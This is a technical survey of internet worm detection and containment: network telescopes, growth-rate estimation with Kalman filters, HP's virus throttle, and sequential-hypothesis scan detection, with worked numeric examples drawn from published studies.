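### Telescopes in 2025 and 2026

Telescopes have shrunk since then because IPv4 addresses are scarce. Network operators can no longer get new blocks from the regional registries, so unused blocks are valuable. Degen and colleagues report that the San Diego telescope lost 34% of its addresses in about ten years and the one run by Merit Network in Michigan lost 96%. According to *Merit Network Telescope* (Ismail, Hammad and colleagues, 2025), Merit reduced its telescope in 2018.

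Smaller telescopes include one run by SURF, the Dutch research network, and a /18 at CIRCL in Luxembourg, which BSidesLuxembourg's *Finding meaning in /dev/null* (2026) describes. For Kempen, Mok and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Cloud View of Internet Background Radiation*, the alternative was to rent. They collected traffic at 336 addresses from five cloud providers for under three weeks in April 2025, at a cost of about $1,400. The formula 1/(ps) gives the average wait at each for a machine making 10 random scans a second:

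| Telescope | Addresses | Average wait for the first scan |
|---|---|---|
| San Diego | 10.9 million | 39 seconds |
| Merit | 476,000 | 15 minutes |
| SURF | 66,300 | 1.8 hours |
| CIRCL | 16,384 | 7.3 hours |
| Rented cloud addresses | 336 | 15 days |

The San Diego telescope now covers 0.254% of IPv4, or one address in 394. CAIDA's page still gives the share as about 1/256, so anyone who multiplies the telescope's counts by 256 will underestimate worldwide scanning by about a third. Telescopes can also lose data because of equipment problems. Traffic at San Diego grew a thousandfold between 2002 and 2022, and the telescope sometimes drops packets. At Merit's telescope, Ismail and colleagues found 28,549 hourly files missing since October 2005, about one hour in six.

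Scanners may also avoid telescopes whose addresses are well known. In blocks of equal size, San Diego's addresses received traffic from at least 19.9% fewer senders than Merit's or SURF's. Kempen and colleagues found that only 0.6% of 941,000 scanners appeared at San Diego, SURF and the cloud addresses, but the overlap is probably that low mostly because so few cloud addresses were sampled. A source generally had to reach 10 of the 336 cloud addresses within 15 minutes to count as a scanner there, which would require a random scanner to send about 140,000 packets a second. When Degen and colleagues compared blocks of equal size at San Diego, Merit and SURF, 37% of senders appeared in all three within an hour.

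Better evidence of selective scanning is that about 6,850 scanners appeared only at the cloud addresses, even though San Diego has 32,000 times as many addresses. These scanners concentrated on encrypted web and mail services, whereas those found only at San Diego or SURF most often tried Telnet, an old remote-login service that botnets of household devices exploit.

### IPv6

IPv6, the successor to IPv4, has 2^128 addresses, and a single ordinary subnet has 2^64. At its worldwide peak of 55 million scans a second, Slammer would have needed more than 10,000 years to cover one such subnet. Random scanning therefore finds almost nothing in IPv6, and very little of it reaches a silent telescope. *A Detailed Measurement View on IPv6 Scanners and Their Adaption to BGP Signals* (Egloff, Hiesgen and colleagues, 2025) cites an early telescope with 2^80 addresses that received 12 packets in 16 months.

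People do scan IPv6, using lists of addresses likely to be in use. Tanveer, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling IPv6 Scanning Dynamics*, found that the number of scan packets reaching a large content delivery network each week grew about a hundredfold between the start of 2022 and the start of 2024. To attract scanners to unused blocks, they announced routes to the blocks, registered domain names and web certificates for addresses inside them, and had some addresses added to public lists. Traffic to the blocks rose about a thousandfold.

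But those packets come from scanners that read the sources where the researchers had advertised, so they are no longer a random sample. Without a known p to divide by, the count cannot be scaled up to a worldwide total. CAIDA received funding in 2025 to build telescopes that cover both IPv4 and IPv6 at several sites, along with honeypots, which are decoy machines that answer whoever contacts them.

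## How early can exponential growth be recognised from sparse data?

The number of scans reaching unused addresses can rise for many reasons besides a worm. If a warning system uses a fixed traffic threshold, a low threshold causes frequent false alarms, and a high one delays detection until the worm is no longer rare.

Zou, Gao and colleagues (2003), in *Monitoring and Early Warning for Internet Worms*, proposed detecting worms by the trend in scan traffic. A worm's early growth is nearly exponential, so its scans increase by about the same percentage in each interval. A person running a large port scan may send just as many packets, but has no reason to send 45% more every minute. The alarm therefore depends on whether the estimated growth rate settles at a positive value.

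### From scan counts to a growth rate

The method divides time into short intervals and writes the logistic equation for a worm's spread in steps:

I(t) = (1 + α) I(t−1) − β I(t−1)²

I(t) is the number of infected machines after interval t, and α is the growth constant K introduced earlier, expressed per interval. The second term, in which β = α/N, represents the slowdown as the worm runs out of machines to infect, and has little effect early on.

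Nobody can observe I(t) directly. If the monitors cover a share p of all addresses and each infected machine sends η scans per interval, the monitors receive

y(t) = ηp I(t−1) + w(t)

where w(t) is the observation noise. Combining the two equations leaves one that contains only the counts:

y(t) = (1 + α) y(t−1) − (β/ηp) y(t−1)² + noise

An analyst can estimate α from this without knowing how fast the worm scans. Zou and colleagues used a Kalman filter, a standard procedure for revising an estimate each time a new measurement arrives. In every interval it repeats three steps:

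1. It predicts the new count from the previous count and the current estimates of α and β.
2. It subtracts the prediction from the count that actually arrived.
3. It corrects the estimates by a fraction of the difference. The fraction is large at first and shrinks as the estimates become more certain.

The noise in successive intervals is correlated, which biases this simple version. Zou and colleagues accepted the bias because a filter that removes it must estimate more quantities and converges more slowly.

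The method still uses a level alarm as a trigger. Each port has its own threshold, and the filter starts after, for example, three consecutive intervals above it. If the estimate of α then settles around a positive constant, the system declares a worm. If it settles around zero, or does not settle for a long time, the system attributes the surge to something else. Zou and colleagues do not specify how steady the estimate has to be, so an operator would have to choose a threshold for this.

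### An example with four counts

Suppose that the monitors receive 20, 29, 42 and 61 scans in successive intervals. For comparison, suppose that in another case somebody starts a large scan in the second interval and keeps it running, so that the counts are 20, 60, 61 and 59. A filter that starts without any prior guess, and ignores the small second term, gives these estimates:

| Interval | Worm: scans | Worm: estimate of α | Large scan: scans | Large scan: estimate of α |
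|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | – | 20 | – |
| 2 | 29 | 0.45 | 60 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 42 | 0.45 | 61 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 61 | 0.45 | 59 | 0.10 |

An alarm set at 55 scans would go off two intervals earlier for the harmless scan than for the worm. The estimated growth rate distinguishes them because it stays at 0.45 for the worm and falls towards zero for the harmless scan.

An increase of 45% per interval corresponds to a continuous growth rate of ln 1.45, or about 0.37 per interval, and a doubling time of 1.9 intervals. Real counts would be less tidy. A random count that averages 20 has a standard deviation of √20, or about 4.5, which is 22% of the count. At 61 the figure is 13%. The uncertainty in the growth rate shrinks much faster, because each new count is larger and also lengthens the series:

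| Counts used | Estimated growth rate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | none | – |
| 20, 29 | 0.37 | −0.20 to 0.94 |
| 20, 29, 42 | 0.37 | 0.11 to 0.63 |
| 20, 29, 42, 61 | 0.37 | 0.22 to 0.52 |
| The same and a fifth count of 88 | 0.37 | 0.27 to 0.47 |

After two counts, the traffic might still be shrinking. After three, it is almost certainly growing, but the doubling time could be anything from about 1 to 6 intervals. This is enough for an early warning, which only needs to establish that the growth is real.

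The ranges account only for chance, but background traffic also introduces error. If 15 of the first 20 scans were steady background traffic and 5 came from the worm, the counts would be about 20, 22, 26 and 30. The apparent growth rate would then be 0.14, even though the worm was growing at 0.37.

### The simulated outbreaks

Zou and colleagues tested the filter on simulated outbreaks, with monitors covering 2^20 addresses, or one in 4,096. Their simulated Code Red outbreak had 360,000 vulnerable machines, ten of them infected at the start, and each infected machine sent an average of 358 scans a minute. They scaled up one network's records to get a background rate of 29.5 scans a minute and set the trigger at twice that rate.

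The filter started after 128 minutes, when the worm had infected roughly 430 machines. The estimate of α settled, though it was still rough, between 199 and 223 minutes, as the worm spread from 1% to 2% of the vulnerable population. In 100 repetitions, the worm took 200 to 258 minutes to reach 2%. The filter did no worse in the faster runs, because it started earlier and the worm's scans stood out more from the background.

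The Slammer simulation assumed 100,000 vulnerable machines and 4,000 scans a second from each infected one. With one-second intervals, the estimated growth rate had settled by 45 seconds, when the worm had infected 1% of the vulnerable machines, but the estimate was too high. Zou and colleagues attribute the overestimate to the step equation, which treats compound growth within an interval as simple growth. Longer intervals increase the error. With five-second intervals, the true growth rate was 0.47 per interval, but the step equation would give 0.59.

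The right interval depends on the worm's speed, which nobody knows in advance. Zou and colleagues suggest recording the time of every scan and running several filters in parallel, each with a different interval.

I would treat the figure of 1% to 2% as a best case. The simulated worms followed the same equation that the filter assumes, and the researchers judged by eye when the estimate had settled. They had no background data for Slammer, so they used Code Red's. They report no runs without a worm, so there is no false-alarm rate for detection this early.

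### Estimating the vulnerable population

In this notation, the earlier formula K = sN/2^32 becomes α = ηN/2^32, so anyone who knows α and the scan rate can work out the number of vulnerable machines:

N = 2^32 α/η

This estimate is available long before growth slows, and it tells defenders how large the outbreak could become.

The filter also estimates β, so N can be calculated as α/β, but the result is inaccurate early in an outbreak. When a worm has infected 1% of vulnerable hosts, the shortage of new ones has slowed its growth by only 1%, which is too little to detect in noisy counts. In the Code Red simulation, the formula with η gave a noticeably better estimate of N.

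But it needs a separate measurement of η. Early on, a telescope records too few scans from each machine to measure this, so Zou and colleagues proposed placing monitors on the outgoing links of ordinary networks, where they would record most of what an infected machine on that network sends. The monitors would have to cover many networks because scan rates can vary with each victim's connection, as Slammer's did.

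Any error in α causes a corresponding error in the estimate of N. If the four counts above came from four-second intervals and each infected machine sent 4,000 scans a second, the estimate of N would be 100,000, with a 95% range of about 59,000 to 140,000. With only the first two counts, the range would run from below zero to 250,000. Uncertainty in η would widen both ranges.

### How many addresses are enough?

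A worm that scans at random is as likely to hit an unused address as a vulnerable machine. By the time it has infected 1% of the vulnerable machines, it has therefore also hit about 1% of the monitored addresses, however fast it scans. This sets a limit on what any estimator has to work with:

| Monitored addresses | Worm scans received, on average, by 1% infected |
|---|---|
| 15 | 0.15 |
| 256 (a /24) | 2.6 |
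| 65,536 (a /16) | 660 |
| 1,048,576 (Zou and colleagues) | 10,500 |
| 16.8 million (a /8) | 169,000 |

This helps to explain a result that seems to contradict the simulations. In *Deterministic and Stochastic Models for the Detection of Random Constant Scanning Worms*, Rohloff and Başar studied a sequential probability ratio test. After each packet, the test updates a score of how much better a worm explains the arrival times than background traffic does, and it raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. No other test needs fewer observations on average at the same error rate. Rohloff and Başar even gave it the worm's exact scan rate and population.

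It still could not detect Code Red before 10% of the victims were infected unless the false-alarm rate was around 10% or more. Against Slammer, it achieved a very low false-alarm rate only after at least 14% were infected. Rohloff and Başar conclude that passive monitoring of local addresses cannot give a warning that is both quick and reliable.

But their simulated traffic comes from a network with 15 monitored addresses, which would have received about two Slammer scans by the time the worm had infected 14% of its victims. The simulated background traffic is also much heavier, at 5 packets per address per hour, because it includes all TCP packets. The records that Zou and colleagues used cover only the web port and average about one packet per address every 25 days. The simulated Code Red also sends 10,188 scans an hour, about half the usual estimate. The result is a good reason for a single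 office not to rely on its own unused addresses, but it is weak evidence about monitoring a million addresses port by port.

A large monitor also helps if the filter uses the number of infected machines instead of the number of scans. Zou and colleagues corrected the count of infected machines for those not yet recorded. With a monitor covering 2^20 addresses, the corrected count gave a smoother estimate of α than the scans did. But by their formula, the correction also multiplies random errors by about 16 with 2^20 addresses, 130 with 2^17 and 1,000 with 2^14.

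### Slow worms and simultaneous starts

A slower worm sends the monitors as many scans before it reaches 1%, but more background traffic arrives in the meantime. In the last doubling before that point, the monitors in the Code Red simulation receive about 5,250 worm scans and 680 background scans. If the worm were a hundred times slower, the same 5,250 scans would arrive among 68,000 background scans. Background traffic varies with the day of the week, so a slow rise of 8% could easily be ordinary variation. Rohloff and Başar likewise found Slammer easier to detect than Code Red.

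Even a fast worm can begin slowly. David Moore of CAIDA wrote on a network operators' mailing list that if Slammer had started on a machine with a slow connection, it might have taken up to an hour to find its next victim. Its scans would have been well below the level of ordinary port scanning, and Moore doubted that anyone would have found them suspicious at the time.

A worm can also start on many machines at once. Zou and colleagues simulated a version of Code Red that first attacked a list of 1,000 known targets. The telescope received no scans during that phase because they all went to real machines. When random scanning began, traffic jumped and the filter started immediately. The estimate settled by 69 minutes, when the worm had reached 2% of its victims. The attacker gained about two and a half hours over the ordinary version, but the alarm came at the same stage of the outbreak.

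Sources that start one after another are harder to handle because they can produce growth without any infection. If the owner of a botnet switches on its machines in growing batches, the scans rise just as a worm's would, which violates the method's assumption that only worms cause exponential growth. Zou and colleagues suggest a further check for flooding attacks, which have only a few targets, but that check would not help with a botnet that scans at random.

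Chance in the first few infections affects when an outbreak takes off more than how fast it then grows. Rohloff and Başar simulated Code Red outbreaks that began with a single machine, and the time taken to infect half the victims differed by hours. The curves were shifted in time but had nearly the same shape, so the growth rate was the same once the outbreak was established.

### Later estimators

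Bu, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Design and Evaluation of a Fast and Robust Worm Detection Algorithm*, a patent application whose first version dates from 2006, replaced the judgement that an estimate has "settled" with a statistical test. The first stage is a running sum that rises when unsolicited packets arrive closer together than usual. When the sum crosses a threshold, the second stage fits the arrival rate

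λ(t) = b + a e^(rt)

by maximum likelihood. Here b is the background, which the fit keeps separate from the worm, and r is the growth rate. The alarm goes off only if r is about 3.8 standard errors above a negligible value. Because the fit uses individual arrival times, nobody has to choose an interval.

Bu and colleagues tested this on a real record of Slammer traffic at a firewall. The alarm came 16 seconds after the first Slammer scan, when unsolicited traffic had risen from 2.5 packets a second to about 6.5. By then, 60 infected machines had appeared in the record, out of an eventual 72,516. Many more may already have been infected but not yet reached that firewall. This is better evidence than a simulation, but it comes from one outbreak of an unusually fast worm.

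In *An Effective Architecture and Algorithm for Detecting Worms with Various Scan Techniques*, Wu, Vangala and colleagues counted new scanning sources and detected a worm like Code Red when 4% of vulnerable machines were infected.

Estimating growth from short series is now common in public health. *Combining digital data streams and epidemic networks for real time outbreak detection* (2025) uses the difference between the logarithms of successive counts, as in the example above, to look for significant growth in a short window. It uses the growth rate r rather than the reproduction number R because estimating R requires further assumptions. In a simple model, R = 1 + r/γ, where γ is the recovery rate. A growth rate of 0.37 means an R of 4.7 if 10% of cases recover in each interval, and an R of 2 if 37% do.

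Kalman filters are also still used for epidemics. *Extended Kalman Filter-Based State Estimation for a Nine-Compartment Nonlinear Epidemic Model* (2026) applies one to a model of COVID-19 in Italy but tests it only on data generated from that model, a weakness it shares with the 2003 worm simulations.

Network telescope research still relies on levels of activity rather than growth for at least some purposes. Kempen and colleagues identified scanners in their 2025 data using thresholds adapted from the Zeek intrusion detection system and adjusted to each telescope. These thresholds flag individual sources that contact many addresses or ports, but do not test whether the number of such sources is growing.

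### The time left after an alarm

In the Code Red simulation, an alarm at 2% infection would have left a little over two hours before the worm reached half of its victims. That is enough time to block a port at many sites, but probably not to patch many machines. In the Slammer simulation, an alarm at 1% infection would have left 49 seconds before half of the victims were infected and 73 seconds before 90% were.

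Collecting the data takes some of those seconds. The monitors have to report to a central site over a network that the worm may already be congesting. Zou and colleagues proposed combining the reports on the way through a tree of intermediate computers, each of which is a possible point of failure. They concluded that only an automatic response could work against a worm as fast as Slammer. False alarms would then be more harmful, because no person would check the alarm before the response began.

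## How does a virus throttle limit connections to new hosts?

The virus throttle needs no warning, because its limit of one new address a second applies all the time.

### The algorithm

Williamson proposed the method in 2002, and Twycross and Williamson built a working version for Linux a year later. The throttle keeps two lists. The working set holds the addresses of up to five machines that the host has contacted recently. The delay queue holds connection requests waiting for release.

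```
for each new connection request, to address d:
    if stopped:                        refuse it
    else if d is in the working set:   send it
    else if the working set has < 5:   add d to the set and send it
    else:                              put it at the end of the delay queue

if the queue holds 100: stopped = true

once every second, unless stopped:
    if the delay queue is empty:
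        if the working set has 5:      discard its oldest address
    else:
        d = address of the first request in the queue
        discard the oldest address in the working set if it has 5
        add d to the set
        send every queued request to d
```

The throttle treats a host as new if its address is not in the working set. It does not check what the packets contain or whether the host replies. It queues each request to a new host, and when it releases one, it also releases any other queued requests to the same host.

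When a second passes with no requests waiting, the throttle removes one address from a full set, which lets the machine contact one new address without delay. Free places do not accumulate, because the throttle removes an address only when the set is full. A machine that has been idle for an hour can therefore contact only one new address immediately, the same as one that has been idle for two seconds.

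The settings came from observations of normal use. The release rate matches the normal rate of new contacts that Williamson found. The limit of 100 came later. Twycross and Williamson observed a range of users, saw that the queue rarely held more than a handful of requests, and concluded that a long queue almost certainly meant something was wrong.

The size of the working set matters less for security. A random address has about a 1 in 860 million chance of being in a set of five recent addresses. A larger set would therefore spare users some delays and give a random scanner only a few extra scans at the start.

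### Two machines compared

Two machines have been quiet for a few seconds, so each has four addresses in its working set and one free place. The one-second timer has just fired. On the first machine, a user opens a web page that loads its text from one new server and its pictures from four others. On the second, a worm starts trying 200 random addresses a second.

| Time | Web user | User's queue | Worm's queue |
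|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The request for the text takes the free place | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 s | The browser requests pictures from four new servers | 4 | 50 |
| 0.5 s | | 4 | 100, and the throttle stops the machine |
| 1 s | The first picture server's request leaves | 3 | – |
| 2 s | The second leaves | 2 | – |
| 3 s | The third leaves | 1 | – |
| 4 s | The fourth leaves | 0 | – |

The user sees the text at once, but the last pictures arrive almost four seconds late. By then all five servers are in the working set, so the next page from the same site loads without delay. The worm sends one scan, and its next hundred fill the queue before the timer fires again.

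A program that tries r new addresses a second lengthens the queue by r − 1 requests a second, so the queue reaches 100 requests after 100/(r − 1) seconds.

The queue counts requests rather than addresses, so a browser that opened six connections to each of 20 new servers would put 120 requests in the queue, and the throttle would treat the machine as infected. Twycross and Williamson also count the repeat requests a machine sends when it gets no answer. Counting each address only once would avoid both problems.

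*Propagation of viruses through an information technology network* (Williamson, Griffin and Norman, 2008), a patent that HP filed in 2003, describes an alarm based on how fast the queue grows. This alarm could respond sooner than a limit on queue length, but it would have to ignore short bursts like the browser's.

### The HP tests

Twycross and Williamson tested the throttle in an isolated laboratory. For the speed tests, they infected a Windows 2000 machine with Nimda, Slammer or a test worm with an adjustable scan rate, and measured how long the queue took to reach a length of 100. The test worm was a harmless imitation that could scan only from machines where the researchers had installed it.

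The predicted times below come from the formula 100/(r − 1):

| Worm | Scans a second | Predicted time | Measured time | Scans let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test worm | 20 | 5.3 s | 5.44 s | 5 |
| Test worm | 40 | 2.6 s | 2.34 s | 2 |
| Test worm | 60 | 1.7 s | 1.37 s | 1 |
| Test worm | 80 | 1.3 s | 1.04 s | 1 |
| Test worm | 100 | 1.0 s | 0.91 s | 1 |
| Test worm | 150 | 0.67 s | 0.21 s | 0 |
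| Test worm | 200 | 0.50 s | 0.02 s | 0 |
| Nimda | 120 | 0.84 s | 0.25 s | 1 |
| Slammer | 850 | 0.12 s | 0.02 s | 0 |

At rates up to 100 scans a second, the measured times to fill the queue are within about 20% of the prediction. At higher rates, the queue filled 3 to 25 times faster than predicted. The most likely explanation is that the worms sent their scans in bursts. If the test worm sent each second's scans in a batch, a batch of 200 would fill the queue almost immediately, while a batch of 80 would not fill it until the next batch arrived a second later. The measured times fit this pattern at both rates.

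Nimda's scan rate is uncertain. Twycross and Williamson give it as 120 a second in their table and about 200 in their text, and Williamson elsewhere said 400. This doesn't change the main result, that at most a handful of a fast worm's scans got out before the throttle cut it off.

Another experiment tested throttles against Nimda on a network of 16 vulnerable machines, with ten runs for each share of machines throttled. Without throttles, the worm took just over 20 minutes to infect all 16. With throttles on every machine, it did not spread at all. Throttles on a quarter or half of the machines hardly changed the time, though they reduced the worm's traffic. With throttles on three-quarters, Nimda infected only about half of the machines in 20 minutes and had not infected all of them after 70.

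### Normal use, and programs with many new contacts

There is less evidence about how the throttle affects normal use. Twycross and Williamson put it on several researchers' machines and received no complaints. Early results from a larger trial, with the throttle on a gateway that many people used, showed no noticeable slowdown.

They also recorded traffic from an 80-port switch on HP's internal network and ran it through a simulated throttle. Most of the traffic passed without delay, and the throttle did not flag any legitimate traffic as a worm. But they called these results preliminary and gave no figures for the length of the delays. All of the users worked for HP, which had developed the throttle.

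Wong, Bielski and colleagues (2005) later compared several kinds of rate limiter. They found that limits based on DNS, the system that translates names into addresses, made substantially fewer errors than limits based on other traffic statistics.

The TCP version counts only the connections that its own machine opens, so a web server can answer thousands of new hosts without triggering it. The throttle causes problems for programs that contact many new hosts themselves. A switch manual from HP, which later sold the throttle, lists peer-to-peer file sharing, notification services and network management scanners as unsuitable for it, along with NetBIOS and WINS, which Windows machines used to find one another by name.

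The UDP version counts every outgoing packet as a connection attempt, so a server that only answers short UDP queries from many clients would look infected.

HP left such cases to the administrator. In the release notes for the Linux product, HP (2005) advised administrators to find the program that set off the alarm, treat it as a virus if nobody recognises it, and loosen the settings if it is a known program.

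A white paper from HP explains how to choose settings for a particular server. The administrator sets the working set to the number of machines the server normally connects to at the same time, allows a very long queue, and sees how long the queue gets. In HP's example, with a working set of four and one release every three seconds, the longest queue was 42. HP set the maximum queue length to twice that number and the alarm to about 50, which is 20% above 42.

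A queue of 42 is much longer than the handful that Twycross and Williamson saw on users' machines, although the slower release rate explains some of the difference. Loosening the settings for a busy server also lets a worm on that server connect to more new hosts, and servers often have fast connections.

### On an infected machine

Once a worm is running, legitimate connections are delayed because they wait in the same queue as its scans. Conrath's *Time to 'throttle' computer viruses* reports Williamson's example of 400 waiting requests, only five of them legitimate. The first version of the throttle delayed all 400. A later version looked for what most of the requests had in common. If 99% of them were going to the port Slammer attacks, it could give priority to the rest.

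A worm's scans can also displace legitimate addresses from the working set, because each address the throttle releases replaces the oldest one in the set. If the throttle keeps releasing scans, after five seconds the set can consist entirely of addresses the worm chose, and the throttle then treats the user's own mail server as new.

A more serious objection is that the throttle runs on the infected machine. The Linux version intercepts packets just before they reach the network card, so a worm cannot avoid it by building its own packets. But a worm with full control of the machine can turn the throttle off, which takes a single command in HP's Linux product.

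The alternative is to run the throttle on other equipment, as HP did with its switches. HP's *Virus Throttling (5300xl Switches Only)* describes a limit on routed traffic, which passes from one part of a network to another. The limit would not affect a worm attacking machines in its own part of the network.

Forged addresses are another problem for a throttle that doesn't run on the host itself. Twycross and Williamson designed their throttle to work on a gateway too, where it keeps a separate working set and queue for each sender address. A worm like Slammer, which needs no reply, could put a new sender address on every packet and get an empty working set each time, unless the gateway rejected forged addresses.

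### A worm slower than the release rate

A worm can also avoid the alarm by scanning no more than once a second. The queue then never fills, and the worm can make up to 86,400 scans a day until someone notices it. At two scans a second, the queue fills in 100 seconds, and about 100 scans get out. If 360,000 machines were vulnerable, as with Code Red, those scans would have less than a 1% chance of finding one.

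An attacker who knows the settings would therefore scan just below the limit. Slammer would have had to slow down by a factor of about 4,000 to do this. Code Red made about six scans a second, so it would have had to slow down only by a factor of six.

The limit is weaker still where vulnerable machines are close together. In HP's 16-machine test, about one address in 16 on the local network belonged to a vulnerable machine. A worm that searched only that network at one scan a second would find a vulnerable machine about every 16 seconds.

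### Instant messaging

An instant-messaging worm can send itself to everyone on the user's buddy list, so it does not need to guess addresses, and nearly every message reaches a real account. Neal Hindocha and Eric Chien argued at the 2003 Virus Bulletin conference that such worms would spread too fast for throttling to work.

*Virus throttling for instant messaging* (2004) used data from the normal use of a messaging server with 710 users and concluded that throttling would slow and stop instant-messaging worms. It also concluded from the users' buddy lists that, even without a throttle, worms would spread more slowly and less completely than Hindocha and Chien had predicted.

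Williamson explained in SC Media's *IM security* that people chat with a small group of contacts that changes slowly, and that the size of this group hardly depends on the length of their buddy list. The throttle tracks each user's recent contacts and blocks messages once the user has tried to reach more than a few others within a set period. Williamson said the sample settings, a group of five and a period of one day, would let a user write to two people outside the group each day.

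A worm that picks names at random from a list of 50 would choose someone outside the group of five 90% of the time, compared with half the time for a list of ten. The machines of users with the most contacts, which could otherwise spread a worm furthest, therefore trigger the throttle soonest.

This depends on the worm not knowing whom the user has contacted recently. A worm that could read the user's chat history might send itself to all five recent contacts without being slowed, and then to two more people. Seven recipients is still far fewer than a list of 50, but the outbreak may continue if recipients readily open what friends send them.

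The messaging server can enforce this limit, so a worm on the user's machine cannot turn it off. The same approach led to a throttle for email.

### Does the shape of the network matter?

The instant-messaging work was part of a wider argument about contact networks. For a worm, the contact network consists of the machines or people that each infected machine can reach. In some networks a few members have very many contacts, and protecting those members can stop an outbreak. In 2004, Balthrop, Forrest and colleagues, in *Technological networks and the spread of computer viruses*, argued that this rarely works for computers, and that throttling does not depend on the network's shape. They compared four networks:

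- Any machine on the internet can try almost any address, so there are no especially well-connected machines to protect.
- Shared administrator accounts linked 382 machines at a large corporation so densely that protecting the best-connected ones would have been useless.
- In a network of email address books at a university, defenders would have to protect the best-connected 10%.
- In a network of actual email traffic in a corporate department, they would have to protect 87%.

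A worm's author can also change the network the worm spreads over by changing how it searches for targets. Nimda looked for web servers at random addresses. If it had followed the links on web pages instead, it would have spread over a network of a very different shape. A defence designed for one network could therefore fail against the next worm.

A throttle limits how fast each machine can contact new hosts, regardless of how many hosts it could contact. Balthrop and colleagues calculated that a limit of one new web server a second would slow Nimda by a factor of 400, so a spread that took a day would take more than a year. They cautioned that normal traffic must differ clearly from the worm's, and that the slowdown would be smaller if only some machines had the throttle.

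I think the argument supports throttling in principle, but not any particular rate limit. At one new contact a second, a worm would get through a 100-name address book in under two minutes. That limit severely slows a random-scanning worm only because nearly all its scans fail. Where nearly every contact is real, the limit has to be much stricter, which is why the instant-messaging throttle uses a period of days. Balthrop and colleagues did not simulate a throttle on any of the four networks, and their only worked example is a worm that scans at random.

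### From the laboratory to products

HP announced a throttling product in early 2004 and shelved it within months. According to IT World Canada's *HP puts choke hold on virus throttling*, the product worked on Linux and HP's own operating system, but it needed operating system changes that HP could not make to Windows. Tony Redmond, HP's chief technology officer, also said a product that acts only after an infection was "more difficult to sell".

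HP solved the Windows problem later that year by putting the throttle in a network driver, as TechNewsWorld's *HP Claims Virus Throttler Snuffs Out Worms* reported. An Associated Press story in CRN, *HP Works On Software To Slow Computer Worms*, said the software was running on 50 HP servers and that nobody outside the company had tested it.

HP began selling the virus throttle in 2005. CRN's *HP Software Strangles Worms* describes a $149 package for ProLiant servers and a version for ProCurve 5300 switches. The Linux edition followed in August, according to Internet News' *HP Fights Viruses With Open Source* (2005).

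The Linux product kept the laboratory version's working set of five and release rate of one request per second, but its response to a long queue was milder. It alerted the administrator when the queue reached 160 requests and dropped new requests at 200. It did not cut the machine off, so an infected machine could keep contacting one new address every second until somebody dealt with it.

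## What do failed connections and missing name lookups reveal?

A virus throttle treats connections to new hosts the same whether or not anything answers. It therefore slows some busy but healthy programs, and it never raises an alarm about a worm that scans one address a second. Failed connections and missing name lookups can distinguish that worm from a healthy program, because most connections to random addresses fail and a worm that generates addresses at random does not look up a name before it connects.

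### How often connections fail

*Fast Portscan Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (Jung, Paxson and colleagues, 2004) studied incoming connections at two research laboratories in Berkeley. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (LBL) had about 132,000 addresses, fewer than 5% of which had an active machine. The International Computer Science Institute (ICSI) had 512 addresses, 42% of them active. For each outside machine, the researchers calculated what share of the local addresses it tried refused the connection or did not answer.

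Outside machines with no known hostile activity nearly always failed at either all or none of the addresses they tried. About 99.5% of the known hostile machines that contacted LBL failed at every address they tried. That figure overstates how often scanning fails, because LBL's firewall blocked the ports that most of them were trying. At ICSI, the failure rates of hostile machines ranged from 60% to 100%.

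The share of connection attempts that failed was much more informative than the number of failures, because some scanners try thousands of addresses a day and others only a few.

### The sequential test

Jung and colleagues used this difference to build a detector called Threshold Random Walk. It uses the same kind of sequential test that Rohloff and Başar applied to packet arrival times, but its evidence is whether the first connection to each address succeeds.

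Suppose that a healthy host's connections succeed with probability θ0 and a scanner's with probability θ1. The test keeps a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observed outcomes if the host is a scanner, divided by their probability if it is healthy. The ratio starts at 1, and each outcome multiplies it:

- A success multiplies it by θ1/θ0, which is less than 1.
- A failure multiplies it by (1 − θ1)/(1 − θ0), which is more than 1.

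The test classifies the host as a scanner if the ratio reaches an upper threshold η1, and as healthy if it falls to a lower threshold η0. While the ratio is between the two, the test waits for another connection.

The thresholds depend only on the error rates that the operator will tolerate. Let α be the highest acceptable probability of flagging a healthy host, and β the lowest acceptable probability of flagging a scanner. Any series of outcomes that ends at η1 is at least η1 times as probable for a scanner as for a healthy host. Adding up all such series shows that the test is at least η1 times as likely to flag a scanner as to flag a healthy host. So η1 can be no larger than the ratio of those two probabilities, and a similar argument gives a limit for η0. Abraham Wald, who developed the method, used these limits as the thresholds:

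η1 = β/α and η0 = (1 − β)/(1 − α)

Jung and colleagues set α to 0.01 and β to 0.99, which gives thresholds of 99 and 1/99. They assumed that 80% of a healthy host's connections succeed and 20% of a scanner's. A failure then multiplies the ratio by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and a success divides it by 4. Three failures in a row bring the ratio to 64, which is not enough, and a fourth brings it to 256. A single success along the way cancels one failure:

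| Connection | Scanner: outcome | Ratio | Healthy host: outcome | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | failure | 4 | success | 1/4 |
| 2 | failure | 16 | success | 1/16 |
| 3 | success | 4 | failure | 1/4 |
| 4 | failure | 16 | success | 1/16 |
| 5 | failure | 64 | success | 1/64 |
| 6 | failure | 256, flagged | success | 1/256, cleared |

The test therefore flags a host once it has four more failed connections than successful ones, however slowly it connects. It would usually catch a worm within a working day, even if the worm scanned only once an hour.

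The average number of connections needed to decide about a scanner is roughly the total change required in the logarithm of the ratio, divided by the average change per connection:

[β ln(β/α) + (1 − β) ln((1 − β)/(1 − α))] / [θ1 ln(θ1/θ0) + (1 − θ1) ln((1 − θ1)/(1 − θ0))]

With these settings, the formula gives an average of 4.50/0.83, or 5.4 connections. This is slightly below the exact average of 6.6 because the formula assumes that the ratio stops exactly at 99, when it has to jump to 256. The overshoot also reduces the error rate in each direction to about 0.4%, from the 1% the operator asked for.

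Detection takes longer where random connections succeed more often. If 40% of a scanner's connections succeeded, the formula would give 11.8.

### Results at the two laboratories

Jung and colleagues compared the test with two intrusion detection systems on the same records. Bro, since renamed Zeek, flagged a host after 20 different addresses, counting only failed connections for some common services. Snort flagged a host that contacted five addresses within a minute. The results at LBL were:

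| Detector | Alarms that were correct | Scanners flagged | Average addresses contacted before the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential test | 96% | 96% | 4.1 |
| Bro | 100% | 15% | 21.4 |
| Snort | 62% | 13% | 14.1 |

The average of 4.1 is lower than the theory predicts because most real scanners had almost no successes at all.

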